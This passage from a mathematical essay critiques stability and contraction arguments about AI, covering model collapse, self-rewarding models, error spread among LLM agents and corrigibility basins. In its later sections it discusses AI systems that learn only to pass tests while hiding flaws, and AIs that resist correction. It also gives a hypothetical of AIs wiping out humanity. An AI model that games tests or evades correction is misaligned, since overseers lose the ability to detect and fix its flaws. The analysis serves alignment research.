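λ(1 + Ld/c) < ½.

Here d is the Wasserstein distance between the best model and the real data, c is the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood at θ*, and L is an upper bound on how quickly that curvature varies from one data point to another. If the best model matches the real data exactly, d = 0 and the condition becomes λ < ½, so more than two-thirds of the training data must be real.

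The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Let H be the Hessian of the average negative log-likelihood on real data at θ*, and K the same matrix for the model's own samples. Differentiating the optimality condition gives the Jacobian of one generation:

J = (H + λK)⁻¹λK.

If H is positive definite, all eigenvalues of J are at least 0 and below 1, so any positive share of real data makes the fixed point stable when samples are unlimited. When the best model is perfect, H = K and ρ(J) = λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.9 at λ = 9. The experiments fit this calculation. In a test on photographs of faces, a diffusion model trained only on its own output produced steadily worse images, while one trained on half real and half synthetic images stayed about as good as with real images alone. That mixture has λ = 1, twice the theorem's limit for a perfect model.

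### Perfect imitation is the identity map

As λ grows, the real data lose influence and J approaches the identity matrix. In the limiting case, a successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution, and exact training reproduces that distribution (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*). Every model is then a fixed point, and ρ = 1. Errors neither grow nor shrink, so the sampling errors of successive generations add up.

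Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs contain some phrase, and its successor learns from a random sample of 1,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 contains the phrase. In that case, a successor that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample never produces the phrase, and neither does any later generation. If every generation is trained this way, the expected share stays at 0.1%, but the phrase eventually disappears with probability 99.9%.

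Bertrand and colleagues prove a similar result for a Gaussian distribution refitted in each round to n samples from the previous fit. The variance estimate is correct on average in every round, but the expected standard deviation shrinks geometrically to zero. With n = 100 and a single variable, it falls by about 0.25% per round and halves in about 275 rounds. Rare runs with very large variances keep the average variance constant while nearly every run collapses, as with the randomly chosen matrices earlier.

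Outside data supply the missing pull. Let P be the outside distribution, Qₜ the model's distribution in round t, and α the share of outside data. With exact training,

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − α)(Qₜ − P).

The gap shrinks by the factor 1 − α per round. With α = 0.1, it halves in about seven rounds and falls to 1% of its original size in 44. This is Bertrand and colleagues' perfect-model case again, with α = 1/(1 + λ). Sampling noise still keeps the typical error from shrinking to zero. At α = 0.1, the typical long-run error is about 2.3 times the sampling error of a single round.

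The share can change from round to round. After t rounds, the remaining fraction of the gap is the product of the factors 1 − αₛ. Zenil and colleagues point out that the gap can still close when the shares shrink to zero, if they sum to infinity. If the share in round t is 1/(t + 2), counting from t = 0, only 1/101 of the gap remains after 100 rounds. If it is 1/(t + 2)², the gap never shrinks below half its original size, for the same reason that gradient descent with those learning rates stopped halfway to the minimum.

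The loop converges to P, whatever P contains. If the outside text repeats a common misconception, so will the model.

### Language models that reward themselves

Some developers train a language model on its own judgements of its answers, without any outside signal. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a contraction argument for this method. In their version, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is log πₜ(y | x), its log-probability under the current model πₜ. A penalty of strength b keeps each new model close to the last.

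Their analysis follows one number, κₜ, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. It equals 1 for a completely confident model and is large for one that spreads its probability over many answers. They derive the bound

κ_T ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U),

where T is the number of rounds, U is a limiting value, and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)). Each round uses n samples, and c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round.

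The argument also assumes that the model class contains the ideal result of each update, that the top answer always beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, and that b is at most on the order of 1/√n. Fu and colleagues use these assumptions to bound the share of prompts on which the final model lacks confidence in its top answer. They conclude that the influence of the initial model decays exponentially.

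However, this training can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Minimising their training loss exactly raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/b and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose b = 1 and the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. Over four rounds, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. κ falls towards 1 as the theorem predicts, but the model's top answer never changes. A contraction in κ therefore does not make different models converge on the same answer, since two models that start with opposite top answers each become more confident in their own. Zenil and colleagues argue more generally that when one model family supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a rising score can reflect growing internal agreement.

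The claim about initial influence is also weaker than it looks. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on low-confidence prompts is proportional to

(1/√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Since c covers the initial model, κ₀ is at most 1/c. The bracket therefore lies between 1/√c and 2/√c for every T, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The remaining 1/√c factor can be huge. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With c that small, 1/√(nc) falls below 1 only if n exceeds a billion samples per round. Since c also covers later rounds, nobody can compute the bound before the run.

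### A threshold for errors that spread between agents

In a group of language-model agents, one agent's false claim can enter the next agent's prompt. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with equations from epidemiology. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on a particular false claim. The matrix A records who reads whom, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 otherwise. In each round, an agent adopts the claim from each believing source with probability β and drops it with probability δ. (β no longer refers to the smoothness of a loss.) If the sources act independently,

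sᵢ → (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ)].

The bracket is the probability that at least one source succeeds. When all the sᵢ are small, products of them are negligible and the update becomes linear:

s → ((1 − δ)I + βA)s.

A has no negative entries, so the spectral radius of this matrix is exactly 1 − δ + βρ(A). A small error grows in the long run if **βρ(A) > δ**. If βρ(A) < δ, the claim dies out from any start, because the full update never exceeds the linear update, which decays to zero.

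For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if every agent reads every other, 2 for a star in which a hub exchanges messages with the other four, and 0 for a one-way chain. With δ = 0.1, an error therefore spreads in the fully connected group once β exceeds 0.025 and in the star once it exceeds 0.05. The criterion predicts no growth in the chain for any β.

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted an agent as infected when its output contained that codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each layout, then searched a grid for the values that best reproduced the average infection curve.

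| Layout | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Infected at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The curves fit well, with mean squared errors of about 0.001, but each fit uses two parameters and four points. The experiment also provides little evidence about how agents correct false claims, because they have no reason to reject a meaningless codeword.

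In the chain, βρ(A) is below δ, yet 92% of the agents ended up infected. The codeword can reach the fifth agent in four rounds, while correction at a rate of 0.005 takes about 138 rounds to halve an infection. This is the transient growth of non-normal matrices, and the task ends before the transient is over.

The criterion can also overpredict spread. When Xie and colleagues placed a filter between agents to check claims and block false ones, the fitted β fell to between 0.04 and 0.07 and the fitted δ fell to zero. βρ(A) − δ was still positive, between 0.07 and 0.15, so the model predicts that every agent eventually adopts the claim, but only 4% to 18% had adopted it by the end of the runs. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, not a deployment guarantee.

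It also doesn't account for where the error starts. In two star-shaped systems, a false claim that began at the hub infected every agent, while one that began at another agent infected 10% to 16%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the leading eigenvector of A, but in a system with a hub and three workers, the hub's weight in that vector is only √3 (about 1.7) times a worker's.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses a related threshold. It estimates an effective reproduction number for false claims, which is above 1 when the claims sustain their own spread. For six agents over five rounds, the number was 1.08 without a defence and 0.81 with one. Compounded over the five rounds, that is 47% growth without the defence and a 65% fall with it. The defence matters, but the growth without it is not explosive on that timescale.

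*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measures how agents that evaluate one another spread preferences for particular reasoning strategies. Liu's matrix has ones on its diagonal, which amounts to setting δ = 0, so its spectral radius cannot be below 1. The spectral radius was about 1.002 for a chain of three agents, even though the preferences faded along the chain. Liu acknowledges the problem and suggests subtracting the identity matrix in future work.

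### Chain, star and mesh

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) tested whether such quantities predict errors in a real task. Copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct updated a record containing a number, a letter and a level through 12 steps of fixed arithmetic rules. In the chain, one agent performed each step. In the star, four agents proposed a result at each step and a judge decided. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised their own and voted.

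For each layout, Parks and Alharthi took the matrix P of who passes messages to whom, with rows rescaled to sum to 1, and computed

M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹ = I + 0.9P + 0.81P² + …,

which adds up influence along paths of every length. They expected a larger ρ(M) to go with more error. Over 100 trials per layout, the opposite happened.

| Layout | ρ(M) | Average cumulative error | Model calls per trial |
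| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 12 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 96 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 60 |

The cumulative error is the sum, over the 12 steps, of the distance between the recorded number and the correct one.

Parks and Alharthi attribute the reversal to accumulating noise. Suppose each step adds an independent random error of typical size σ and passes on earlier errors unchanged. After t steps the error is around σ√t, and the sum of these errors over T steps grows like σT^(3/2). Averaging four independent agents halves σ, so the chain should have twice the error of the other layouts. The observed ratios are 1.77 and 1.69.

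The explanation is right that the spectral radius leaves out new errors, which help set the noise floor, but the rest of it fits the task poorly. One rule multiplies the number by 1.25, so applying it 12 times would enlarge an error almost fifteenfold. The judge and the vote don't average the agents' answers. If one of four agents makes a slip, an average keeps a quarter of it, while a vote can remove it completely. The star used five times as many model calls as the chain, and the mesh used eight times as many, so extra checking may account for much of their advantage.

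Parks and Alharthi propose multiplying ρ(M) by a factor that reflects averaging, which is 1 for the chain and at least 0.5 for the star and mesh. The corrected values are 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the star and mesh. They report that the correction puts the chain highest, but by their formula it is still lowest.

Three layouts are also too few to test a ranking. If all six possible orders were equally likely, a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur one time in three. The paper reports a rank correlation of −1 between ρ(M) and error, but the star and mesh have the same ρ(M), and allowing for the tie gives −0.87. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that three ranks have essentially no statistical power. The same weakness affects their best result, in which the condition number of M, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, correctly ranked the layouts by how much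 a change to the starting number affected the final one. The averages for the chain and mesh were 238 and 247, with standard deviations near 200, so another 100 trials could easily reverse their order.

A more basic problem is that ρ(M) describes long-run behavior, but the task ends after 12 steps. For the 12-agent chain, every power of P up to the eleventh carries an error forward undiminished. The twelfth and higher powers are zero, but by then the task is over. The comparison also represents the layouts differently, since the chain's matrix covers all 12 steps while those for the star and mesh cover the agents within one step. When the matrices cover the whole task, all three layouts run strictly forward in time, and ρ(M) is 1 for each.

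Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, analyse how errors spread through a finite workflow rather than in the long run. They compare paired runs with and without an injected error to estimate how strongly each agent passes the error on. They put these estimates into a matrix W that covers every agent call in the order of execution, and sum I + W + W² + … up to the length of the longest path. Each call can affect only later ones, so ρ(W) is zero for every workflow and, unlike the finite sum, cannot distinguish between them. Across three base models, predictions based on the sum of how much an injected error would change the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the changes directly.

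## Stability results offered as alignment guarantees

Some papers treat a stability result as evidence that an AI system is, or will become, aligned with what people want. Suppose someone proves that a system's errors, goals or harm signals converge to a fixed point. To get from there to alignment, the argument needs five premises:

1. The state captures what matters.
2. The update map is the one the real system follows.
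3. The fixed point is good.
4. The system starts inside the region of attraction.
5. The path to the fixed point is acceptable.

### What the mathematics proves

Once someone has chosen a state, a map and a fixed point, a Lyapunov function can prove that repeatedly applying the map brings the state to the fixed point from anywhere in a region that contains the measured starting state. A barrier function can prove that the path avoids a listed set of unsafe states. No stability theorem shows that the numbers in the state represent anything people care about, that the map is accurate, that the list of unsafe states is complete, or that the fixed point is good.

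A fixed point can even become more stable as it gets worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a number τ between 0 and 1. Human verification of strength T raises it and a drift pressure D lowers it:

dτ/dt = T(1 − τ) − Dτ.

Alignment converges to T/(T + D) from every starting point, at rate T + D. With T = 0.3 and D = 0.1, it settles at 0.75. Raising D to 0.9 lowers that value to 0.25 and makes convergence three times as fast. Without any verification (T = 0), complete misalignment is exponentially stable.

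*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) has a similar gap between stability and alignment in a section titled "Alignment as a stability condition". Control pulls the average goal of a group of agents towards a target at rate γ, while selection for whatever the environment rewards adds a push s. The average goal settles at a stable point a distance ‖s‖/γ from the target, so it is off target unless s is zero. The paper also notes that misalignment can grow temporarily when the Jacobian is non-normal, which affects whether the path to that point is acceptable.

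*Interactive Alignment* (2026) takes a safer approach by starting with a population of AI agents that look after humans, then asking which principles would make that population a stable fixed point as the agents' preferences evolve.

Sometimes even the convergence is assumed. *CENTRY* (2026), a model of AI risk under regulation, defines V as the sum of squared amounts by which three risk ratings exceed their limits. It assumes that whenever V is positive, its expected change is at most −pB + (1 − p)A, where p measures how effective regulation is. It concludes that V falls on average if p > A/(A + B), which is the assumption rearranged. *CENTRY* acknowledges adding this assumption, but showing that regulation reduces risk would require evidence that real regulation satisfies it.

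Self-improvement can change the update map. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a system may revise the mechanism that selects its future changes, so a guarantee for the old mechanism needs checking again. Checking each new rule separately is not enough, because two rules that each send every state to zero when used alone can make the state grow when they alternate, as in the example with joint spectral radius 2.

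*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a guarantee that covers every intermediate policy, which a convergence proof usually does not. In the paper's model, an AI either asks for oversight or acts alone in each situation. Suppose its policy switches from asking to acting in one situation at a time, and no switch lowers the AI's own value from a fixed starting point. Under the paper's conditions, no switch lowers the human's value from that starting point either. The guarantee concerns expected value, so a rare accident could still become worse, and it does not cover other kinds of policy change.

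### A harm signal that stays bounded

Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025), in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, propose giving each agent in a group an internal harm signal. The signal of agent i is a list of numbers Eᵢ, whose length should be larger when the agent predicts more harm to others. At each step,

Eᵢ → γEᵢ + g(zᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) − α Σⱼ LᵢⱼEⱼ.

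Here γ sets how long the signal persists, and g is a learned function of the agent's observation, action and reward. The graph Laplacian L encodes which agents communicate with each other, and the last term spreads signals between neighbours with strength α. A second network predicts the signal each available action would produce. The agent loses reward if its signal differs from an average of these predictions, weighted towards low-signal actions, or if its neighbours' signals are large.

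The stability result assumes that the inputs to g are bounded, that g has a Lipschitz constant ℓ (its output changes by at most ℓ per unit change in its inputs), and that

‖γI − αL‖ + ℓ < 1.

It concludes that the signals stay bounded forever. The proof has two steps. Because its inputs are bounded, g never exceeds some length K. The other terms multiply the old signals by γI − αL, whose spectral norm q is below 1. Repeating the step gives

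largest signal at step t ≤ qᵗ × largest signal at the start + K/(1 − q),

which is the earlier bound for persistent noise, with g in the role of the noise.

The proof needs a small repair. The norm q bounds how much the matrix can stretch the combined length of all N signals, but the proof applies it to the largest single signal. For a hub connected to 16 other agents, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and the symmetric Laplacian from the paper's training algorithm, q is 0.9, but if every signal equals 1, the hub's next signal is 1.05 even before adding g. Applying q to the combined length instead fixes the proof and gives a long-run bound of √N·K/(1 − q).

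The proof never uses the requirement on ℓ beyond showing that g is bounded, because g does not take the signal as an input. The requirement has a cost, though. L has an eigenvalue of 0, so q is at least γ. With γ = 0.9, ℓ must therefore be below 0.1, which limits how strongly the signal can respond to a harmful event. (An appendix also derives a limit of 0.025 on α, while the paper's default is 0.05. The default still meets the condition above, since q stays at 0.9.)

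Suppose g is zero. It is bounded, its Lipschitz constant is 0, and the norm condition still holds. The signals shrink by at least 10% a step and fall to about 0.5% of their starting size within 50 steps. In the proposed training algorithm they start at zero, so they stay there whatever the agents do to anyone. The forecasting network can predict them exactly by always outputting zero, which makes every action look equally harmless. The penalty vanishes, and the agents pursue only their task reward.

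Training could plausibly produce a signal fixed at zero. The alignment objective in Rathva and colleagues' paper rewards small signals, so a signal fixed at zero gets a perfect score, and none of the losses they write out includes measured harm.

The safety claim depends on a separate assumption that expected harm is "monotonically related" to the length of the signal. This wording is too weak, because a signal that is always zero satisfies it trivially, and so would a signal that shrinks as harm rises. A useful version would require the signal to grow by some minimum amount as harm grows, in the situations that trained agents reach. The boundedness proof does not use or establish this stronger assumption.

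Rathva and colleagues include a remark titled "Boundedness Does Not Imply Alignment" and leave convergence to socially good behaviour as an open problem. They present their framework as a concept and report no experiments.

### Bounded drift during self-improvement

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in a running system. The language model Qwen3-8B answers a task, an evaluation scores the answer, and the model tries to improve it using a prompt built from the scores. This loop ran for up to 20 cycles on each of 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering.

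Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one. It is a weighted sum of differences in meaning (weight 0.38), in the distribution of recent answers (0.29), in structure such as length and number of lines (0.21), and in vocabulary (0.12). They fitted the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to human judgements of drift on a few calibration tasks.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index |
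| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

All three averages are below the threshold, but the index had a standard deviation of 0.12, so a task one standard deviation above the overall average of 0.335 would be above the threshold. There were no violations of the explicit constraints on answers in the programming and mathematics runs, but there were 170 in the truthfulness runs, more than half of them fabrications. It's unclear how often the loop converged, because the paper reports both that 173 of the 189 tasks converged and that 72.5% did not.

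The index measures change, whether good or bad. Deleting "not" from a safety warning barely changes the index, while replacing a wrong solution with a right one may change it a lot. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a misaligned starting point.

Their stability result concerns the expected drift d. They assume that it follows

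d → Ld + Lμ,

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle and L is now a single number between 0 and 1. Setting the new drift equal to the old gives the limit Lμ/(1 − L), and the map is a contraction, so d converges to it.

The algebra is right, but the recurrence is an assumption. Elsewhere the paper assumes that each cycle changes the drift by at most L times the change in quality, which lets drift accumulate and gives no reason for old drift to shrink. The paper also doesn't estimate L, and its measurements fit the recurrence badly. Programming quality rose by 0.123 over roughly 7 cycles, so μ was about 0.017, and a limit of 0.32 would require L to be about 0.95. Starting from zero, drift would then cover less than a quarter of the distance to its limit in five cycles, but the measured drift levelled off within three to five.

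Even if the recurrence were accurate, L < 1 would guarantee only that the limit is finite. With μ = 0.02, the limit is 0.18 for L = 0.9 but 0.48 for L = 0.96, which is above the alarm threshold. To keep the limit below a tolerable drift D, L must be below D/(D + μ), which is 0.957 for D = 0.44. A developer would need a precise estimate of L and a separate reason to think that a drift of 0.44 is tolerable. The limit also applies only to average drift, so individual tasks could drift much further.

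### Must safety decay in an isolated group?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, they argue that a group of agents cannot keep evolving, learn only from itself and stay safe all at once. They represent safe behaviour as an ideal distribution π* over texts, and measure the loss of safety as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π* from the group's distribution. This divergence is large when the group rarely produces texts that are common under π*.

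Part of the argument uses a standard inequality from information theory to show that once the group is isolated, the information its weights contain about π* cannot increase. But that information can stay constant, for instance if the agents learn new mathematics while whatever governs their safety stays fixed. Retaining the information also doesn't determine behaviour, since a model can retain everything it learned about which of two answers people prefer and still always give the other one.

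The argument for actual decay relies on sampling. A finite batch of training text may contain no examples of a rare kind of safe output. Wang and colleagues assume that the probability of that output then shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. Their result applies once parts of the group's safe behaviour have become that rare.

Even at that stage, the average probability does not necessarily fall, because rounds that overrepresent the output can offset the losses, as they did for the rare phrase in the previous section. Sampling can erase rare harmful outputs in the same way. The divergence also increases when the group's answers lose variety, even if they remain safe. If π* contains many safe answers and the group ends up giving one polite refusal to everything, the divergence is infinite. So the theorem describes one way safety can decay, and the abstract's word "impossible"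 is too strong.

Wang and colleagues did find decay when they ran two self-evolving systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One updated its weights by reinforcement learning, and the other accumulated shared memories. In the first, the harmfulness of answers under a jailbreak attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and accuracy on a truthfulness test fell. The second lost resistance to attacks more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. The attack was already effective at the start, and without a matched system that received outside data, the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decay.

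These results are compatible with those of Sahoo and colleagues, whose loop is not isolated. It scores every answer against a reference solution and feeds the evaluation back to the model. As with retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic data, this outside information can pull the system back. Wang and colleagues recommend similar measures, such as an external verifier that filters the group's training data or a periodic return to an earlier checkpoint.

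### The basin of attraction around corrigibility

The best-known stability argument for alignment, in Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), has no equations. Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction.

A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, whereas an ordinary agent prefers successors that share its own, so any error in them persists. The corrigible agent doesn't need to know the overseer's preferences well to predict that the overseer would want its approximation of them to improve. Developers could therefore start with an imperfect system and let each generation help correct the next. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, and the usual view of the problem to walking along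 a balance beam.

The argument depends on the strength of correction, the width of the basin and the size of the largest disturbance, as a toy model shows. Let x be the AI's error, and suppose that correction halves it each round, but only while |x| < 1 (the basin). Each gain in capability then adds a disturbance. If every disturbance is smaller than 0.5, an error that starts in the basin stays there. But a single disturbance of 1.5 moves the error from zero to 1.5, where correction no longer works.

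When there is more than one kind of error, stability also depends on the direction of the error. Christiano accepts that some small changes would move an agent away from its intended behavior, and proposes designing agents so that their likely successors avoid those changes. He describes the argument as "still not quite right and not at all formal".

*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (Dearnaley, 2024) extends the claim to any sufficiently capable AI that is roughly aligned. The AI would have to accept that fallible humans made its goals, that they would want those goals to match their own, that any mismatch is a design flaw, and that their wishes take priority over its own. It would then see reason to help fix the mismatch. On this view the target is large, because the four points are short and follow from general facts about engineering and evolution.

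As evidence, Dearnaley reports that GPT-4 agreed that people would want an AI with mistaken goals to correct them, and suggests that GPT-4 was already inside the basin. The answer shows that GPT-4 could state the argument, but is little evidence that it would act on it. The follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), makes the same distinction by requiring the AI to care about what people want as well as understand it. It also requires that the AI stay willing to change its goals, and that the changes make net progress without leaving the basin. A proof of convergence would have to establish this last requirement.

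Dearnaley also concedes that "corrected" covers a case in which AIs wipe out humanity, later realise this was a mistake and recreate it. In that case the system converges to alignment, but only after a catastrophe.

### When the overseer is wrong too

Wei Dai (2022) points out in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that the overseer may also have distorted values. People may put too much weight on a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or be careless about messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. An AI that faithfully follows such an overseer inherits the errors.

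Let x be the AI's error and y the overseer's. Suppose that in each round the AI closes half of the gap between them, and the overseer, influenced by the AI, closes a tenth of it:

x → x + 0.5(y − x),  y → y + 0.1(x − y).

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4, so the disagreement shrinks by 60% each round but the shared error remains. If the AI's error starts at x = 3 and the overseer's at y = 1, both settle at 1.33. The AI ends up agreeing perfectly with its overseer, whose values are further off than at the start. If the overseer also removed 5% of the error in y each round, the spectral radius would fall to 0.96 and both errors would shrink to zero.

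That extra correction corresponds to a basin around human values, which Dai argues the case for corrigibility needs. If this basin exists, it would also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, which would weaken the case for preferring corrigibility.

One reply is that the basin is probably thick in some directions and thin in others, so people could reach good values if they were careful enough. Dai doubts they will be, given how few people study the problem. Another reply is that corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong guess about values. Dai answers that an overseer with bad habits of thought could also lock in errors, whereas developers might be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had learned. A further comment is that there could be several stable outcomes, some terrible by present standards, each reached through steps people approved at the time.

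*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent. An agent can respond to every human intervention and still do harm, and an agent that ignores intervention can do good. The paper defines corrigibility more narrowly than Christiano, who includes helping people clarify what they want. Under the paper's definition, a proof that responsiveness is stable would not show that the outcome is good.

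### Errors that testing does not reveal

In practice, correction also depends on which flaws developers can see. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) expects testing to remove the visible flaws quickly, leaving developers with no known problems to work on. The remaining flaws would appear only under new conditions, for example after an AI has run several large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Gillen compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake and then promising that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear.

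Split the error into a visible part v and a hidden part h. If each round of testing halves v and leaves h alone, the visible error falls to 0.1% of its original size in ten rounds, while the hidden error stays the same. Training against observed bad behaviour could be worse, because it may only teach the system to pass the tests. The update is then

v → 0.5v,  h → h + 0.5v.

Every measurement improves, but v + h never changes.

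The best counterargument is that better tools can reveal hidden errors. Interpretability research might find flaws that don't show in behaviour, and a mostly honest AI might report its own. Gillen agrees that such work helps a little, but expects the benefit to level off soon and considers this route to advanced AI almost certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every available test, and acknowledges that this method can overestimate the risk by including implausible flaws or underestimate it by missing real ones.

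### What a proof would have to specify

A proof of the basin claim would need a state that includes the overseer's errors and the AI's hidden errors, and an update map that covers training, the AI's proposals and people's decisions about them. It would also need a measure of misalignment V that is small only when the system's behaviour is acceptable. Outside a stated tolerance, V would have to fall by at least a known amount each round, even after the largest disturbance that a gain in capability can cause. To show that a particular AI starts inside the basin, developers would need an upper bound on its V, obtained by a test that the AI cannot pass by recognising it, before they give the AI the power to cause irreversible harm. Because V can fall every round while people are being hurt, the proof would also need a separate limit on harm during those rounds.
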